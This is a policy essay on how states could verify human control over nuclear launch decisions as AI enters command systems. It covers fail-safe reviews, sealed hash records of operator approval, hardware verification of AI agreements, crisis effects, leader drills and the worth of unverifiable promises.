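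Two governments could also exchange descriptions privately. In 1992, a Pentagon advisory committee proposed such an exchange, in which the United States and Russia would give each other an overview of their command structures and draw up a shared lexicon of command terms. A modern version might cover what raises an alert, who may order a launch and what happens if nobody answers. Neither side could be sure the other had told the truth, but a description that matched years of intelligence would deserve some belief. Officers who had read it would also be less likely to mistake a routine procedure for preparation to attack. Panda proposes an exchange among experts on verification, which could achieve some of this before governments were ready to negotiate.

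### Observed exercises

A state could invite foreign officers to watch a launch exercise. They might see a commander receive a report, two people authenticate an order and a crew turn its keys. The exercise would show that people can carry out each step, but not that a launch requires them.

Observers would learn more if they chose part of the test. At the start of the exercise, they could draw a card to choose which sensor the hosts turn off, then see whether the warning officers notice. The hosts could still put their best officers on duty and run a demonstration version of the software instead of the real one. An ally with officers permanently in the warning centre avoids most of these problems, because the hosts could hardly keep up an act every day for years.

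Promises about objects that observers can see are easier to check. Depp and Scharre want the United States to rule out nuclear weapons on drones that can return to base, because a government could send one on patrol before anyone had decided to attack. Gubrud and Altmann note that most uncrewed vehicles have no room for a crew, so an inspector can easily recognise them. The American B-21 bomber is harder to classify, because it will carry a crew on some missions and is due to be able to fly without one on others.

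### Fail-safe reviews

In a fail-safe review, a state comprehensively examines its own nuclear systems for ways that weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authorisation. Because the state investigates itself, a review needs no treaty or foreign inspectors. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, is the main campaigner for these reviews.

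The United States has held two nuclear failsafe reviews. Senator Sam Nunn urged the George H. W. Bush administration to start the first, according to Andreasen's *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (2024). Defence Secretary Dick Cheney set up a committee to conduct it, chaired by former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) describes what is public about its work. The committee had to examine how well the command system handled both halves of the always/never dilemma. To keep its work independent, it heard from outside experts, used red teams and considered dissenting views.

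The committee paid particular attention to two devices. One was a lock for nuclear weapons at sea that a crew could not open without a code. The other could destroy a weapon after launch, which would let leaders undo an otherwise final mistake. The committee also recommended stricter personnel screening, crisis communications among several countries, and agreements to consult after nuclear incidents.

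Andreasen says the committee authorised more than 50 steps, but the government removed large parts of the committee's report before releasing it. NTI finds compelling evidence that the Pentagon fitted the coded locks to its missile submarines, finishing in 1996 or 1997, but very little about what happened to the idea of destroying weapons in flight. The Pentagon also clarified procedures for the messages that carry launch orders, according to at least one public statement. The section on reducing risks with China remains entirely secret.

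Congress ordered the second review in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2022 and told the Pentagon to model it on the first. According to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*, it covered nuclear weapons, NC3 and the systems that warn of an attack and assess it. NTI reports that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing, but it does not report the findings. People outside the government therefore know that the review covered the parts of the system where AI is most likely to appear, but not whether the reviewers found any AI there.

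Reviews are the best available way for a state to convince itself that humans control its nuclear decisions. Reviewers with full access can read the code, trace the wiring and interview officers in confidence, none of which a foreign inspector could do. They can examine every claim in the table, including whether a president would have a real choice.

AI makes it harder to review nuclear systems. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that three assumptions earlier reviews could make may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can test a technology adequately. A review's findings may also go out of date sooner. The 1992 committee could recommend a lock and expect it to work the same way years later, but developers may retrain a learning system several times before the next review. A state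 that uses such systems would need a smaller review after each major change.

Leaders may also steer reviewers away from the most sensitive question, whether an order is sound. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, divides nuclear safeguards into those that ensure forces obey only genuine orders, those that limit the damage if an enemy takes over one part of the system, and those that test the soundness of the order itself. Commanders readily accept the first two because these protect their own control, but they often resist the third because it constrains them. A president might therefore welcome a report on hackers but ignore one that found presidential briefings left no time to question the software.

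A review is less useful to allies and least useful to adversaries, who see only that it took place and, years later, a few of its results. Still, it might encourage other states to conduct their own. Since 2023 NTI has worked with partner organisations on workshops with experts and officials from Britain, China, France, India and Pakistan. If several states carried out reviews, they could compare their methods without revealing the faults they had found.

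### Sealed records of human approval

Gubrud and Altmann proposed the most detailed scheme for proving that a person approved an attack, designed for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The scheme checks individual attacks after they happen, because they thought it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option, and too intrusive to try.

When an operator orders an attack, the console saves what the screen showed, the commands it received, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes identifying the operator and the commander. The state keeps this record secret. A device beside the console computes a hash of the record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed even one bit. The device stores the hash with the exact time. Gubrud and Altmann call this device a "glass box" because every country knows how it works. A second glass box on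 the weapon logs the moment of firing and receives the same hash over the weapon's communication link.

Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit from time to time and collect the hashes, which reveal nothing about the attacks. If another country later alleges that a weapon acted by itself, the organisation asks the accused state for the record of that attack. It checks that the record matches the hash and that the order came before the shot. The accused state can choose which details to reveal.

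This method is a clever way to separate proof from disclosure, but what it can prove is limited. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. A hash can show that nobody altered a record afterwards, but not that the record was genuine to begin with, so a state could seal a video of an officer pressing a disconnected button. The video also cannot show whether the officer understood the screen.

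In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that under this scheme the prospect of detection after the fact, together with inspections and national intelligence, should be enough to deter cheating. A state that uses drones every week would have to forge hundreds of records without a mistake. The deterrent may be weaker for nuclear weapons, because a state might use them only once and there might be no inquiry afterwards. Gubrud and Altmann say that their model is sufficient for non-strategic targets but that strategic weapons may need stronger measures.

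Sealed records would be more useful for the false alarms that come before any launch. The frequent threat conferences of 1979 and 1980 suggest that a warning centre can produce plenty of records without a war. Suppose two rivals stored hashes of what their warning officers saw and decided. After a frightening incident, one could open a single record to show that its officers had rejected a false alarm, and the other could check that nobody had written the record later to calm things down. The devices would have to seal a record at fixed intervals, whether or not anything had happened, because if they made hashes only during alerts, the rival could tell when alerts occurred.

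### Tools for verifying agreements on AI

Researchers have recently worked out ways to check agreements on advanced AI in general. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six, which they call layers:

- security features inside AI chips that log what the chips do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
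- programmes that protect whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each verification method could in principle reveal a violation by itself, so a violator would have to defeat all of them. The methods that depend on chips and sensors still need much research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is optimistic that states could verify many such agreements, but finds that most of the methods are years from ready.

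Most of this work does not fit nuclear command, because it concerns computing on an industrial scale. Baker and colleagues cover activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and note that small AI systems may be enough for narrow military purposes. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies ways to track and inspect chips, leaves out consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors. Soviet planners designed an automatic launch system with the computers of the 1980s, so limits on advanced chips would not prevent one. Even a large model that analyses satellite images would need far fewer chips to run than to train.

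*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports two more hopeful arguments. Mauricio Baker suggested in 2023 that checking AI might be no harder than checking nuclear weapons if agreements focused on things like chips. Focusing on chips helps with checking the training of advanced models, but not with checking a small launch program. Hickey (2024), drawing on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, recommends making permitted and restricted systems easier to tell apart. This suggests a useful design for nuclear command, in which warning computers have no electrical connection to launch equipment and a person has to carry a code between them. Reviewers could confirm the separation by following the cables, although it would not stop software from misleading that person.

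The proposal closest to verifying a human in the loop comes from *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). It describes a secure processor, attached to an AI chip, that could certify what the chip is doing or block it from breaking a rule. States might use such processors to prove to each other that their drones require human approval. The paper calls this idea "quite speculative" and identifies the main difficulties. A processor that only certifies can stop doing so at any moment. One that enforces a rule gives a stronger guarantee, but an army could replace it with an unrestricted chip when war broke out. Other states would also need to check the installation without learning too much about the weapon.

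A nuclear state would also have reason to refuse because a device that can block a forbidden launch might, through a fault or a hidden flaw, block a legitimate one. No government is likely to accept that risk from equipment its main adversary helped design.

People are harder to replace than chips, and they are still the most likely source of information about how officers behave. No sensor could have revealed that the KGB's London officers doubted their own reports. But human testimony can be weak evidence, and Oleg Gordievsky's account is still disputed. Baker and colleagues warn that the value of whistleblowers and interviews depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are. These sources may not reveal an automatic launch mode, because very few people need to know about it.

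### What changes in a crisis

All these methods work best in peacetime, when an automatic launch is least likely. For example, an inspector who examined Perimetr on an ordinary day could truthfully report that it was unable to launch anything, but that report would be out of date once the leaders sent the preliminary command. A change of alert level can alter a system this way without anyone breaking a promise, because the crisis procedures were always part of the design. An accurate description of the peacetime arrangement is therefore of little use for verifying human control in a crisis unless it also covers each higher level of alert.

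Predelegation is harder to detect because it may consist only of a letter in a safe or a spoken order. A human still approves the launch, so a state that promised "human control" has kept its promise. But that human may now be an officer who has one radio and cannot see the satellite data. If a rival had verified how well the president's briefing worked, its checks would not cover the officer's decision.

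Lost communications may also silence a monitoring device when other governments most need it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rival believes there is a 5% chance that a state is preparing to launch automatically, and that a state doing so would switch off its monitor 90% of the time. In peacetime an honest state's monitor fails only 1% of the time, so silence raises the rival's estimate from 5% to 83%. In a war, jamming and damage might silence half of all honest monitors, and the same silence would raise the estimate to only about 9%. A broken link that would be alarming in peacetime might therefore mean very little in wartime, but a frightened government could easily forget to adjust for this.

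Sealed records would also come too late to inform a decision to launch on warning. An inquiry into whether a person approved an attack could take weeks, while the president would have only a few minutes to decide. Records of false alarms could help calm a dispute that lasted days before any nuclear exchange, but they would not help an officer judge whether missiles already on a screen were real or whether a person had ordered their launch.

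Some states may not want others to know whether humans control their nuclear forces. To frighten an opponent, a government could claim that its forces were automated, as in the scenario Schwartz and Horowitz tested. It could also promise human control while secretly keeping an automatic mode. Good verification would expose either claim if it were false. A leader who expects to threaten automation one day therefore has a reason to reject inspections now. Because this is true even if the present system is entirely under human control, refusing inspection is weak evidence of cheating.

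However, an adversary does not need certainty to act sensibly. Panda advises against worst-case thinking in verification. If NATO thought there was a small chance that Russia's forces would respond automatically to strike aircraft, it could keep patrols further from the border and announce flights in advance. Those precautions would be easy to take and would also help if a nervous person were in charge instead. Assuming the worst could lead NATO to attack Russia's command system first, which would create the emergency that an automatic mode is designed for.

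### What drills can show about a state's own leaders

A government can test its own people much better than a rival's. In a drill, examiners could present a president with a false alarm that the radars did not support, then record whether the president asked about the radars, how long the answer took and whether any adviser objected. If the president approved a strike without asking, that one drill would be enough to show a serious problem.

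Passing a drill is much less informative than failing one. Suppose a president rehearses once a year and correctly rejects a false alarm all four times in one term. Even if the rehearsals were a fair sample of real alarms, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the president would make the wrong decision less than 53% of the time. For a warning crew that handled 300 planted alarms without an error, we could conclude with the same confidence that its error rate was below 1%. Drills can therefore measure warning officers' error rates quite well, but they can do little more than reveal obvious failures in a president.

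Rehearsals would not be a fair sample of decisions made in a real crisis. They lack the fear of a real attack, and a president who rehearses only false alarms will learn that the right answer is always to wait. Examiners would need to include some realistic attacks and accept that a president might sometimes be correct to order retaliation. They would also have to keep their data well away from the live system, because in 1979 test data that entered NORAD's live warning system set off a false warning of a Soviet missile attack.

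Practice can even make people too confident. Early in the workshop that Pogrebna and Paul describe, several participants expressed confidence in the procedural safeguards around nuclear weapons. Remarks such as "we've modelled this before" encouraged a belief that leaders could control escalation precisely. Actual heads of government might be more or less prone to this overconfidence, but a government that treated a completed drill as proof of control would be making the same mistake.

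A state that drills its president in doubting the computer would probably keep the results secret, because an enemy would value a record of how the president behaves under pressure. Allies might learn something by taking part, but an adversary would have only the announcement that a drill had taken place. That announcement would still be some evidence that the president takes the possibility of computer error seriously.

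### Whether an unverifiable promise is worth making

States keep some promises that nobody verifies. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, and blinding lasers, although these bans have no compliance measures. States have an added reason to keep a promise of human control over nuclear launch, because doing so is mostly in their own interest. Secretly building more missiles than a treaty allows may give a government an advantage, but secretly letting software launch them mainly increases its own risk of an accidental war. The exception is a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike.

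Promises also influence people inside the state that makes them. Depp and Scharre argue that official policy signals to the armed forces, as well as to other countries, that humans must stay in charge. An engineer who is asked for an automatic launch mode can point to the policy and refuse, or at least ask who approved an exception. A law is firmer than a policy because a later president cannot drop it without Congress. Congress set a precedent in the 1980s when it required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" for the missile defences that President Reagan wanted to build.

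Even a short statement can show that two rival governments share an aim. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* describes the Biden–Xi sentence as less than an agreement but still a win, because after a couple of years of American effort, both governments put the same words in their accounts of the meeting. Future negotiators can start from those words instead of arguing over whether the subject belongs on the agenda.

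Saltini and Pan reply that such commitments may offer "little more than an illusion of safety". The comparison with bullets and lasers supports their caution. A state that breaks those rules risks exposure, because wounds can reveal a banned bullet and a blinded soldier can describe a laser, but an automatic launch mode might leave no evidence until it launched a weapon. A promise can also do harm if others rely on it too much. A commander who is certain that a person controls the other side's missiles may take a risk, expecting that person to hesitate, and a legislature that thinks the problem is solved may never ask for a fail-safe review.

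The reply is a convincing argument against treating a promise as a safeguard, but not against making one. Without a stated rule, engineers have nothing to cite, reviewers have no standard to apply, and a spy who discovers an automatic mode has not found a violation. A promise's value then depends on what the government does next. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. A state could begin before its rivals do by publishing which actions it considers critical, separating its warning computers from its launch equipment, and letting independent reviewers confirm that it has done so.
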